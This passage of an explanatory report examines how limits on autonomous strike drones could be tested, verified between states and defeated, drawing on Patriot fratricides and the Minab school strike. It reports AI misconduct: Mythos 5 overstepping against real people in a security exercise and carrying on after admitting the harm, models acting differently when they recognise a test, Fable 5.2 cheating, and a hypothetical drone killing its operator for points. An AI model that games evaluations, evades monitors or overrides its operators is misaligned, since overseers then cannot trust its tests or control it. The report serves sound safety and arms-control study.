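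AI weapons need some retesting even when their software hasn't been updated. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list loss of performance after deployment among the problems of these weapons. An enemy that starts hanging netting on its tanks can make last month's test results out of date.

### Models that recognise a test

Trials are also only informative if a weapon behaves the same way in a test as in war. A small recogniser can behave differently by accident. For example, if every tank on the test range has the same fresh paint, the recogniser may rely on the paint and miss tanks without it. A more capable AI model may detect that it is in a test and act differently.

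In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, though it caused no real-world harm (AISI 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). AISI then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often they would overstep in a similar way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues 2026) reports that Mythos 5 fully overstepped in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were also much more likely to recognise that the scenarios tested their conduct, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as intended).

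The investigation also found that Mythos 5 had made the opposite mistake in the original incident, describing the real people as simulated, often for invalid reasons. A military model that mistook a battle for an exercise could be more dangerous than one that recognised a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it often answered that its planned action would harm a real person, yet carried on with the action when it resumed the task. Testers who only question a model about its rules could therefore get reassuring answers from a model that breaks them.

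A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and naming the wrong objective shifted them in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is.

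A small experiment by a forum author fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line stating that the environment measured behaviour. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single test environment.

These models are all general-purpose systems that work on computers. The recognisers and AI pilots in today's cheap drones are much simpler, and there is no evidence that they can reason about being in a test. The problem would become serious if the invented force let a capable model plan missions or assign targets in its command network. More trials would not solve it, because if a model follows the rules only when it recognises a test, even a million trials without a failure are evidence only of its failure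 rate in tests.

A fixed monitor applies the same checks in trials and in war. It can also record every engagement it forbids, which can help reveal differences between the two. If the monitor blocked two in every 1,000 proposed engagements during trials but 20 in the first 1,000 of the war, the commander would have good reason to stop launching drones until someone found out why.

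## Proving the constraints to other states

A commander can take her own drones apart and test them, but a rival government usually sees them only from outside. It may still have to judge whether a neighbour that builds 1,000 armed drones a day is about to attack. Mark Gubrud, an arms control researcher, argued in an essay for the Foresight Institute that military production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each would feel pressure to strike first. Rivals would have less reason to strike first if they could confirm that the drones obeyed strict limits. Researchers have proposed several ways to let them check, but most have not been put into practice.

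### Why a rival doubts a software limit

A drone that needs an operator's command and one that picks its own targets can look identical. Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that converting a weapon to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

Inspecting the software would not prove to other states that the constraints hold. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes the common view that states will never permit such inspections, and adds that even clearly written code can be hard to interpret, let alone code that a state has deliberately obscured. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that an army could also pass an inspection and upload a different version soon afterwards. He considers it practically impossible to prove in advance that an armed drone cannot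 attack by itself.

Attestation would help against overnight changes, because inspectors could ask a drone at any time for a fresh signed report containing a hash of its software. But a matching hash shows only that the software is the same as before, and inspectors would still need to know what that software does. They would also have to trust a chip that the drone's owner had installed.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips that might let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. If the chips only report compliance, their owner can stop the reports and break its promises at any time, although the other side could then do the same. Chips that prevent violations would be more reassuring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that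 such hardware both verifies and enforces a rule. But Aarne and Petrie leave open how to stop an army from swapping in unrestricted chips when war breaks out, and how rivals could check the installation without learning too much about the weapon.

Even a perfect chip covers only the drones that carry it. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts, but Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because around 40 countries already have them.

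Countries hesitate to limit themselves when they can't verify that their rivals are doing the same. The Dutch defence minister calls this a "prisoner's dilemma" because a less scrupulous enemy could exploit any limits a country accepts, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026).

The history of arms control is also discouraging. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which let the United States and Russia monitor each other's nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Drone software is much harder to verify than nuclear missiles, which are large and few enough for inspectors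 to count.

But a rival may not need certainty. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a country that fears a stronger neighbour will one day use AI to overpower it. The country can fight a preventive war now or take the risk, and it holds back only if:

chance of being overpowered ≤ cost of preventive war ÷ loss from being overpowered

If the war would do the state 10 units of harm and being overpowered would do it 100, the state tolerates up to a 10% chance of being overpowered. Imperfect evidence that lowered its estimate from 15% to 8% would therefore be enough to prevent the war. A real government could only guess at these numbers, but the model shows why a method with known gaps can still be worth having.

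### Sealing a record of every strike

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to check human control after an attack instead of inspecting the software before it. It works in five steps.

1. When an operator approves a strike, the control station records what was on the screen, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
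2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, calculates the record's hash and stores it with the time.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
4. An international inspection body collects the hashes, but not the records.
5. Later, the inspectors request the records of some strikes, at random or because of a suspicion, and check them against the hashes.

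Altmann suggests a delay of months, though not much more than a year, so that the records no longer help an enemy in the fighting. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

If the record matches, the state has not altered it since the strike. The two glass boxes also show that the command came before the shot and that the console and the weapon were in contact. This is much stronger evidence than a government's word, but it does not prove who gave the command, which Gubrud and Altmann admit is difficult to do. It also does not prove that the operator made a real decision instead of rubber-stamping the software's advice. A record of one approval every 12 seconds would look suspicious, but it would be hard to tell from the record whether a single approval was careless.

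The hashes expose very little. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who stole the inspectors' database would get "only strings of gibberish", but the times stored with the hashes would also show how many strikes the force had made and when. The records themselves expose much more, such as how good the cameras are and what the operators look for. The state would disclose these records only for the strikes that inspectors ask about.

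A hash protects a record from later changes, but it does not ensure that the record was accurate to begin with. A state could let software choose the targets while someone at a console pretended to choose them for the camera. It could also attack with an unregistered weapon that had no glass box, leaving no record to request. Evidence from the ground helps with this second kind of cheating, because a crater with no matching record is a reason for an inquiry. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

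Random checks would be good at catching routine violations. Suppose the invented force makes 30,000 strikes in a month and inspectors request 300 of the records. If 1% of the strikes lacked human approval and their records revealed it, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

If only ten of the 30,000 strikes lacked approval, the chance of finding at least one would be just under 10%. Inspectors would therefore need complaints and witnesses to find rare violations.

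The invented force has a more basic problem, because its drones are supposed to choose their own targets. An accurate record would show that nobody had approved the individual strike, so the force would fail an inspection under a ban on autonomous weapons. It could still use sealed records to prove that its drones kept to their orders. Headquarters would seal each mission order before launch, and inspectors could later compare the place and time of a disputed strike with the area and hours in the order. The glass box would have to number every order and list the drones assigned to it. Otherwise, headquarters could seal several orders covering different areas and disclose whichever one matched the strike.

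The drones also destroy themselves when they strike. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. If the link were jammed, inspectors would have only the sealed order and the evidence on the ground. Altmann lists rules for self-destructing weapons among the unfinished research tasks.

### Reactions too fast for a person

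Outsiders can also look for signs of autonomy without the owner's help. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests using sensors to measure how quickly drones respond to events. Suppose a tank drives out of a wood and the drone above turns to attack it a fifth of a second later. A person could hardly see the tank on a screen, decide and press a button in that time, even with no radio delay.

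The measurement would show that a machine reacted, but not that it chose the target. An operator might have locked the software onto the tank before it entered the wood, and tracking software can recognise a reappearing target faster than any person could. Observers therefore need to know what happened earlier in the flight. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx also react faster than people, and Gubrud and Altmann would permit some of these under a ban, provided that people supervise them.

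A slow reaction proves even less, because a state could program its drones to wait ten seconds before every attack. The pause might make a missile interceptor useless, but it would barely hinder the invented force, whose drones search for armoured vehicles for hours. Reaction times are therefore poor evidence about this kind of force.

Observers may learn more from the number of simultaneous attacks. Altmann would be suspicious of a swarm that split into many independent groups if controlling them would take an unrealistic number of operators. The invented force needed 50 operators to judge 500 requests in ten minutes, so an observer who saw 500 attacks in that time and knew that the force had only ten operators could reasonably challenge it. But observers will seldom know how many operators a force has. Kallenborn adds that drones on pre-programmed routes can also arrive in large numbers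 without individual operators. Drones that change their behaviour when something unexpected happens are better evidence of autonomy.

Wreckage can be even better evidence. A drone that cannot receive remote commands probably operated by itself, and investigators applied this reasoning to the drones without antennas at Zaporizhzhia. Kallenborn also regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That claim is too strong for simple weapons, because the Harpy was hunting radars long before such chips existed. The presence of a chip proves little, because a drone may need one for terminal guidance even when a person picks the target. The invented force would leave a lot of wreckage to examine, although military drones may encrypt or destroy their data.

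These methods don't require the drone's owner to disclose anything. The observer may have more to lose, because publishing a measurement can reveal how good its sensors are. The best-placed observer is usually the enemy, whose evidence outsiders have reason to doubt. Even an accusation from a neutral party can remain unresolved. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology.

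Observation is most useful when combined with sealed records. If an attack were suspiciously fast or large, inspectors would know which records to request, and the owner could clear itself by producing them.

### Active shields

Records and observation can reveal a violation only after the attack. An active shield, a weapon built to work only in defence, would prevent the violation. The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He observed that defence had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack, so even a country that armed itself for defence gave its opponents reason to fear it.

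Drexler thought that machines able to sense, assess and act could change this. In his example, a defence system in space would fire only if it detected a massive launch, such as a thousand missiles at once. Its owner could not use it to attack or to blockade space, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler also suggested making it unable to tell the attacking sides apart, so that it would protect both, as a mountain range might. To convince other countries, the builders could let them inspect key designs, components and production steps. He argued that the inspectors could learn what the system would do without learning how to build one.

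The arming lock in the invented force, like the permissive action link, stops soldiers and thieves from using a weapon without authority, but headquarters can open it at any time. An active shield also has to reject orders from its own government, which makes it more reassuring to a rival but much harder for that government to accept.

Patell and Guest set three conditions for an active shield to reassure a rival:

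- The rival can confirm that the weapon has the limit, that its owner cannot remove it, and that the owner is not building replacements without it.
- Shielded weapons make up a sufficiently large part of the arsenal.
- Neither the owner nor an enemy can easily deceive the weapon about whether an attack has taken place.

Suppose the invented force's country built a map of its own territory into every lock, so that the warheads could arm only there. The drones could then carry out the example order against invading tanks if the box lay inside the country, but not if it lay across the border. Inspectors could examine the locks at the factory. But if the country also had several hundred long-range missiles without such limits, its rivals would still have reason to fear an attack. The locked drones might make that attack easier by defending the country while its missiles struck.

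The limit does not have to be perfect. Patell and Guest note that rivals would change their calculations if the weapons were likely to succeed in defence and likely to fail in a first strike, an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler similarly describes great powers as choosing between "defensive stability" and "offensive superiority".

### "Where am I?" and "have we been attacked?"

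If a lock opens only after an enemy attack, it is hard to define what counts as one. A missile that destroys a city is clearly an attack, but a few drones of unknown origin, a cyberattack on a power station or a skirmish at a disputed border post may not be. The owner has a motive to fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy has a motive to hide a real attack so that they stay locked. Patell and Guest point out that each side would also negotiate for conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

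Whether a weapon has crossed a boundary is a much narrower question than whether a war has started. The answer depends on the weapon's position, not on another government's actions, and negotiators can write the boundary as a list of coordinates. Inspectors can test the limit by choosing drones at random, setting a line across a test range and checking whether the locks close when the drones cross it. They have no comparable way to test whether a lock would detect the start of a war.

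The lock would need the same safeguards against false satellite signals and position errors as the drone's other location checks. Its margin for error would be a strip just inside the border, so the force couldn't use its drones in that strip, even against invaders.

A geographic limit is easier to verify partly because it ignores the reasons for an attack. So a country under invasion could not use drones under such a limit against the airfields that enemy bombers were taking off from. Two countries that claimed the same province would also have to agree on whose map the locks used. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unclear which strikes on an opponent's territory would still count as defensive.

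They also suggest that a drone controlled by a large language model or its successor might distinguish offence from defence well enough to refuse offensive missions, but they rank this among their most speculative ideas. Rivals would have to confirm that the model would behave the same way in war as in their tests, which is hard to show if the model can recognise a test.

### Automatic degradation

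An active shield of this kind stays locked until it detects an enemy attack. Under automatic degradation, the owner's weapons and other assets instead work normally until a trigger detects that the owner has struck first, and then some of them lock or destroy themselves. Patell and Guest's simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres.

| | Active shield | Automatic degradation |
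|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Locked | Working |
| What changes it | Evidence that an enemy has attacked | Evidence that the owner has struck first |
| How the owner could cheat | Fake an attack on itself | Hide its own first strike |
| How an enemy could cheat | Hide a real attack | Fake a first strike by the owner |

An enemy has to suppress a signal to keep an active shield locked, often by jamming it, but has to create a false signal to trigger degradation. Forging a properly signed message is usually harder than jamming, but Patell and Guest note that with physical sensors such as radar, producing a false detection may be easier than hiding every trace of a real attack.

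The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partly automatic penalty of this kind. If a participant notified the UN Security Council of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar vote to override the penalty would reduce the danger of a false alarm in a weapon system, but it could also let a very powerful country escape punishment. Negotiators would also have to settle how long the assets stay locked, since a longer lock deters better but does more damage if the trigger was wrong.

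In the invented force, every arming lock could require a new permit each day from a neutral body. If the body found that the country had struck first, it would stop issuing permits, and within a day none of the 10,000 drones could arm. But the factory could start building drones without the lock. If the country lost one in ten of these a day, the usual rate, it would have about 4,100 working drones after five days and 6,500 after ten. The penalty would therefore last little more than a week unless it also stopped the factory. Patell and Guest suggest that building weapons without the mechanism could trigger the penalty too, but someone would have to detect the new production first.

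The neutral body would also have great power over the country's defence, since it could disable the whole force by mistake or under pressure. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to such a loss of sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should.

### Replacement drones without locks

A state that replaces its drones this quickly can remove the limits on its force without tampering with existing locks. If the hypothetical factory stopped fitting arming locks, drones without them would make up just over half the force after a week. Inspectors who visited once a month could miss the whole change, so they would have to stay at the factory.

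Permanent inspectors there could detect missing arming locks by opening drones at random. Suppose they opened 50 of the 1,000 drones made each day. If 50 of the 1,000 had no lock, the inspectors would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one that day. If only ten had no lock each day, the chance would be about 40% in a day and 97% over a week. At half an hour per drone, the work would take four inspectors.

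Production at undeclared sites is the larger gap. One worker can build four to six small drones a day by hand, so two or three people with enough parts could assemble ten a day, or about 3,650 a year. Drones in the declared force last only ten days on average, but hidden ones would stay in storage. Within a year, a garage-sized workshop could give the country an unlocked reserve more than a third the size of its declared force.

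The country could also divert drones from the declared force and report them as lost in battle. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government lets some of its monitored chips disappear and claims not to know where they went. The invented force loses 1,000 drones a day, many of them without a trace, so ten more would attract no attention. If the locks needed regular permits, the neutral body could refuse to renew the missing drones' permits. This works only on drones that still have their locks, so it would not stop the country from using drones that never had them.

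Civilian drones add to the uncertainty, because an army could arm them later. Aarne and Petrie consider putting restricted chips in them as well, but point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

Inspectors might do better to monitor warheads and fuzes, since explosives plants are harder to hide than a room full of workbenches. They could compare the number of fuzes a plant made with the number of locked drones that left the factory. But armies also hold warheads for other weapons, so the count would never be complete.

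Gubrud and Altmann expect large programmes to be hard to hide because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing. That argument is weaker here, because an unlocked copy of a drone already in service needs little new testing. The people involved may be more likely than testing to reveal a secret programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls whistleblower programmes "likely a key part" of verifying treaties, and Gubrud and Altmann would make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. A hidden plant that built 1,000 small drones a day by hand would employ around 200 people in assembly alone, any of whom might report it. A workshop of three has far fewer potential witnesses, so a cautious rival would assume that some unlocked drones exist and keep enough defences to survive them.

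## How the whole system can fail

An automated strike force could pass every inspection and still kill the wrong people, even with every part working as designed. For example, its locks could verify genuine tokens and its monitors could apply the rules exactly as written, but the order might be based on a ten-year-old map. The table lists five causes of such failures and the limit most likely to prevent each.

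| Cause | Nearest documented case | Limit most likely to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A valid approval based on wrong data | US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, 2026 | A block on any target that nobody has rechecked recently |
| A lawful rule applied to a changed scene | Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003 | Permission that lapses when the scene no longer matches the order's assumptions |
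| One flaw shared by every weapon | Patriot's habit of mistaking aircraft for missiles | Gradual release of new software, and tokens for only part of the force |
| Two automated forces reacting to each other | A US jet's attack on a Patriot radar, 2003 | Human approval for any launch above a set size |
| An embedded AI that pursues its mission against the intent of its limits | None known in a weapon | A monitor and an arming lock that the AI cannot change |

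### A valid approval based on wrong data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A letter from Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) gives at least 175 people.

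The school was once part of a neighbouring military base, but a wall was built to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A December 2025 satellite image in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows the school walled off, with people in front of the building. American targeting data apparently still listed the site as military. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the military's early findings suggested that an American strike hit the school, probably because of an intelligence error about the target.

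The military had at least two chances to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The targeting databases also contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

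AI's role in the strike is less clear. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said that in the wider campaign they relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But no public evidence establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target. Former military officials blamed people and the outdated data those people had supplied to Maven, according to Military Times. O'Connor cites other media reports that mention "an over-reliance on AI", but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

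The best-supported explanation is therefore old data and ignored warnings, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. AI could plausibly have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than people could check them, but investigators have not publicly confirmed this. Lawfare argues that the main problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

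The invented force could make the same mistake if its commander drew the box on an old map or relied on an outdated list of clinics.

A block would protect better than a warning, because a commander in a hurry can dismiss a warning. The software at headquarters could refuse to issue a token for any area that nobody had compared with recent images. The checks would take time but would be feasible. If an analyst needed 20 minutes to recheck a target, 42 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. They would have to examine the new images properly, because clicking "confirmed" without doing so would put a new date on old data.

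Checks after a strike also matter, because the same database may contain other errors. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, not whether a person or a machine decides. According to Cohen, the military had still not begun its usual in-depth intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July. A US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

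People also misidentify targets without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

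All of Ramos's information agreed, but agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. The snipers and machine gunners may have seen the same movement, and the intercepts may have led them to expect an enemy. A rule against firing near the reported positions of friendly troops might have stopped the attack if those reports were current. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between sensors might also have helped, but he still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close combat. His experience is a good reason not to treat human approval as proof that a target is correct, but showing whether people or machines make more mistakes would require error rates for both in similar conditions.

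### A lawful rule applied to a changed scene

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. In automatic mode, a Patriot fires at anything it classifies as a suitable target unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March, a battery's radar display showed a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight towards the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The track met every criterion for a missile, so the crew fired. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew had complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence.

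Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors had contributed to a Patriot battery shooting down a British Tornado. The Tornado's identification system had failed, Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too wide, and the rules of engagement did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. According to FlightGlobal, the battery was also working alone because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf.

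Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets and that two of these engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. That was only about one shootdown per 20,500 flights, but as with the invented force's recogniser, false alarms made up a large share of engagements because real targets were so rare.

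The Army's first attempt to fix the problem contributed to the next shootdown. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado incident to give themselves a second look before firing. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not shoot until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an attack, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor found and shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

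The standby setting had changed the effect of an ordinary order. The invented force could face a similar problem if its commander paused an attack and later lifted the pause so that the drones could resume their search. Any drone already tracking a vehicle might attack immediately. A safer design would return every drone to the track-only state when the pause ended and require a separate command before any could attack.

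The force also needs a way to notice that the scene has changed. Suppose the commander chose the box because civilians had left it, and so expected almost no ordinary traffic. The drones could count moving vehicles of every kind and fall back to track-only if they saw more than 20 in ten minutes. This would work even if they couldn't tell an ambulance from a troop carrier. But the enemy could exploit the limit by driving trucks through the area, so the commander would need a way to restore permission after someone had checked the images.

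Patriot could have had a similar limit, with automatic fire allowed only during a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a much stricter rule, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain such permission, so the rule effectively left Patriot unable to fight. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much this protection for friendly aircraft would have endangered troops on the ground.

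Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, doubts that more human supervision is enough. He argues that a poorly trained crew effectively makes an automated weapon fully automatic, because the crew cannot tell when to overrule it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order before the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

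### One flaw shared by every weapon

Suppose that each of the invented force's 10,000 drones has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a fault that makes it strike the wrong target. If the faults are independent, the average number of failures is:

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1

The actual number of failures will usually be close to that. There is about a 37% chance of none and a 0.4% chance of five or more.

Now suppose the drones have no independent faults, but their shared software has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes them all strike the wrong target. The average is still one failure, but there is a 99.99% chance of none and a 0.01% chance of 10,000 at once. A government can investigate one wrongful strike and compensate the victims. It may have no way to repair the damage from 10,000, which could also start or widen a war. The average number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how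 dangerous the force is.

Frequent updates increase the risk. If the force released a new version every week, and each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one flawed version in a year would be about 0.5%. The 1-in-10,000 figure may be much too optimistic for a target recogniser used on new terrain or against new camouflage. If the chance were 1 in 100 for each version, the yearly chance would be about 41%.

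A flaw shared by every drone is in one respect easier to find than an independent fault, because testers need only one drone to find it, as long as they recreate the conditions that trigger it. But those conditions are hard to anticipate. A recogniser might work well all autumn and then, after the first snowfall, mistake snow-covered tractors for tanks across the whole front.

According to Hawley, operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. The coalition sent about 60 Patriot units to the war, and the Defense Science Board estimated that these units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Even a very rare error could therefore cause a shootdown.

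The invented force could limit the damage by releasing software gradually. If the factory installed a new version in only 100 of the 1,000 drones it built each day, that version would run on no more than about 1,000 of the force's 10,000 drones. Engineers could watch for problems before installing it in the rest. However, a good update would also spread slowly, and a trial in September would not show how the software performs in snow.

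The force could also use two different recognisers, each on half the drones, so that a flaw in only one would affect at most 5,000 drones. But the second recogniser could add flaws of its own, and both might still have the same flaw.

Arming tokens set a firmer limit. If headquarters issued tokens for only the 1,000 drones on a mission, the other 9,000 could not arm, even if their recognisers had the same flaw. When the tokens expired, the 1,000 would have to stop too. This protection depends on the arming locks not sharing a flaw of their own, which is a good reason to keep their software small and change it rarely.

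### Two automated forces reacting to each other

A third Patriot incident in 2003 is a small example of how one system's mistake can provoke an attack by another. A Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which attacked the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board reports that the attacker mistook the battery for an enemy one. The U.S. Army identified the aircraft as an F-16 and reported no deaths or injuries. A pilot flew the F-16, but software could follow the same rule of attacking any radar that appears to be targeting its aircraft.

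Automated systems can also produce absurd results together when neither is faulty. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology textbook on Amazon above $23 million. One program always set its price slightly below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each rule made some commercial sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% with each round of adjustments.

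Retaliation can grow in the same way. Suppose two countries let software launch drones in reply to an attack. Country A launches *a* drones for every drone that attacks it, and country B launches *b*. After each has replied once, the size of the attack has changed by a factor of:

*a* × *b*

If the product is greater than one, the exchange grows. Suppose four drones stray across a border by mistake, each side sends 1.5 drones for every one it detects, and each reply takes ten minutes. The replies contain 6, 9, then about 14 drones. The fourteenth reply, after two hours and 20 minutes, contains more than 1,000. If each side instead sent 0.8 drones for every one it detected, the exchange would end after about 20 drones in total.

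One country's restraint may not be enough to keep an exchange from growing. If country A replies with 0.9 drones for every drone B sends, but B replies with 1.3 for every drone A sends, the product is 1.17, so each round is 17% larger than the last. Neither government can find this danger by testing its own force, because it depends on the other side's rule, which is probably secret.

The invented force is well protected against this kind of escalation as long as people decide on every launch and its drones attack only armoured vehicles inside the box. It would lose much of that protection if its command network launched retaliatory strikes automatically, or if its order allowed drones to attack anything that fired at them.

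A limit on launch size would help even if some replies were automatic. If a person had to approve any launch of more than 50 drones, the exchange in the example would pause for a human decision after 70 minutes, when the next reply would contain 68 drones. A lower limit would pause it sooner but could delay defence against a real surprise attack. The person would also need to know how the exchange began, since a report of 46 incoming drones looks like a deliberate attack unless it mentions the four that strayed.

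There is no well-documented case of two automated forces escalating a war in this way. The arithmetic shows how it could happen, but not how likely it is. The simple model leaves out that real commanders run out of drones, notice mistakes and telephone each other.

### An embedded AI that pursues its mission against the intent of its limits

The best-known story about an AI weapon turning on its own side did not happen. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites and killed its operator when the operator forbade some of the attacks. Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and the story was a thought experiment. The Air Force denied having run such a simulation.

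The thought experiment still illustrates a real problem with scoring. A fixed penalty for harming the operator can work in a short exercise but fail on a longer mission. Suppose a drone earns ten points for each site it destroys, and its operator forbids three of every ten attacks. With ten sites, the drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if nobody can forbid anything. A 50-point penalty for harming the operator cuts the 100 to 50, so obeying scores higher. With 100 sites, obeying earns 700 points, but harming the operator earns 950 even after the penalty.

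The designers could instead give the drone ten points whenever it obeyed an order not to attack. It would then gain nothing by removing the operator, but it might propose bad attacks to earn points when the operator refused them. Scores are useful for teaching software to fly well, but they are a weak way to enforce a limit that must always hold.

There is strong evidence that learned software can work against its designers' intent, but it comes from less dramatic cases. DARPA's AI pilots, for example, trained without a rule against overloading the airframe. This was a gap in their instructions, and nothing suggested that the software was resisting control. General-purpose models have gone further, as Mythos 5 did in the cybersecurity exercise. Its behavior is a reasonable warning about putting similar models in charge of military planning, but it is not evidence about the software in today's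 attack drones.

No public evidence shows an AI in a deployed weapon deliberately working around its operator's limits. The invented drone's AI pilot would probably have no representation of an operator. A more capable AI in the command network could be more dangerous because it might write orders and read the commander's messages.

Several limits would still work if such an AI pursued its mission too aggressively. A separate constraint monitor could block an attack outside the box regardless of why the AI proposed it. The arming lock would stay closed unless a person used the key card to sign a token. These protections depend on engineers keeping the monitor, the lock and the keys out of the AI's reach, including when they update its software.

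But neither the monitor nor the lock can reject a plan that follows every rule and still defeats the rules' purpose. If a planning AI's score depended only on the number of vehicles destroyed, it might always propose the largest box and the longest hours that the rules allowed. Each order would be valid, and the commander might approve it because it looked much like the previous one. To catch this, she would need to compare the order with her goal and ask why a raid on one column of tanks needed 200 square kilometres and six hours.

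## Who may set and change the rules

Every technical limit on the invented force depends on people. The constraint monitor applies rules that someone wrote, the drones run software that someone signed, and the arming lock opens for whoever holds headquarters' private key. These limits can stop a thief, a disobedient soldier or a faulty AI, but not the people with the power to change them. If the official in charge of software cut the 500-metre minimum distance from villages to 50 metres and added the new version to the approved list, every drone would still pass its checks.

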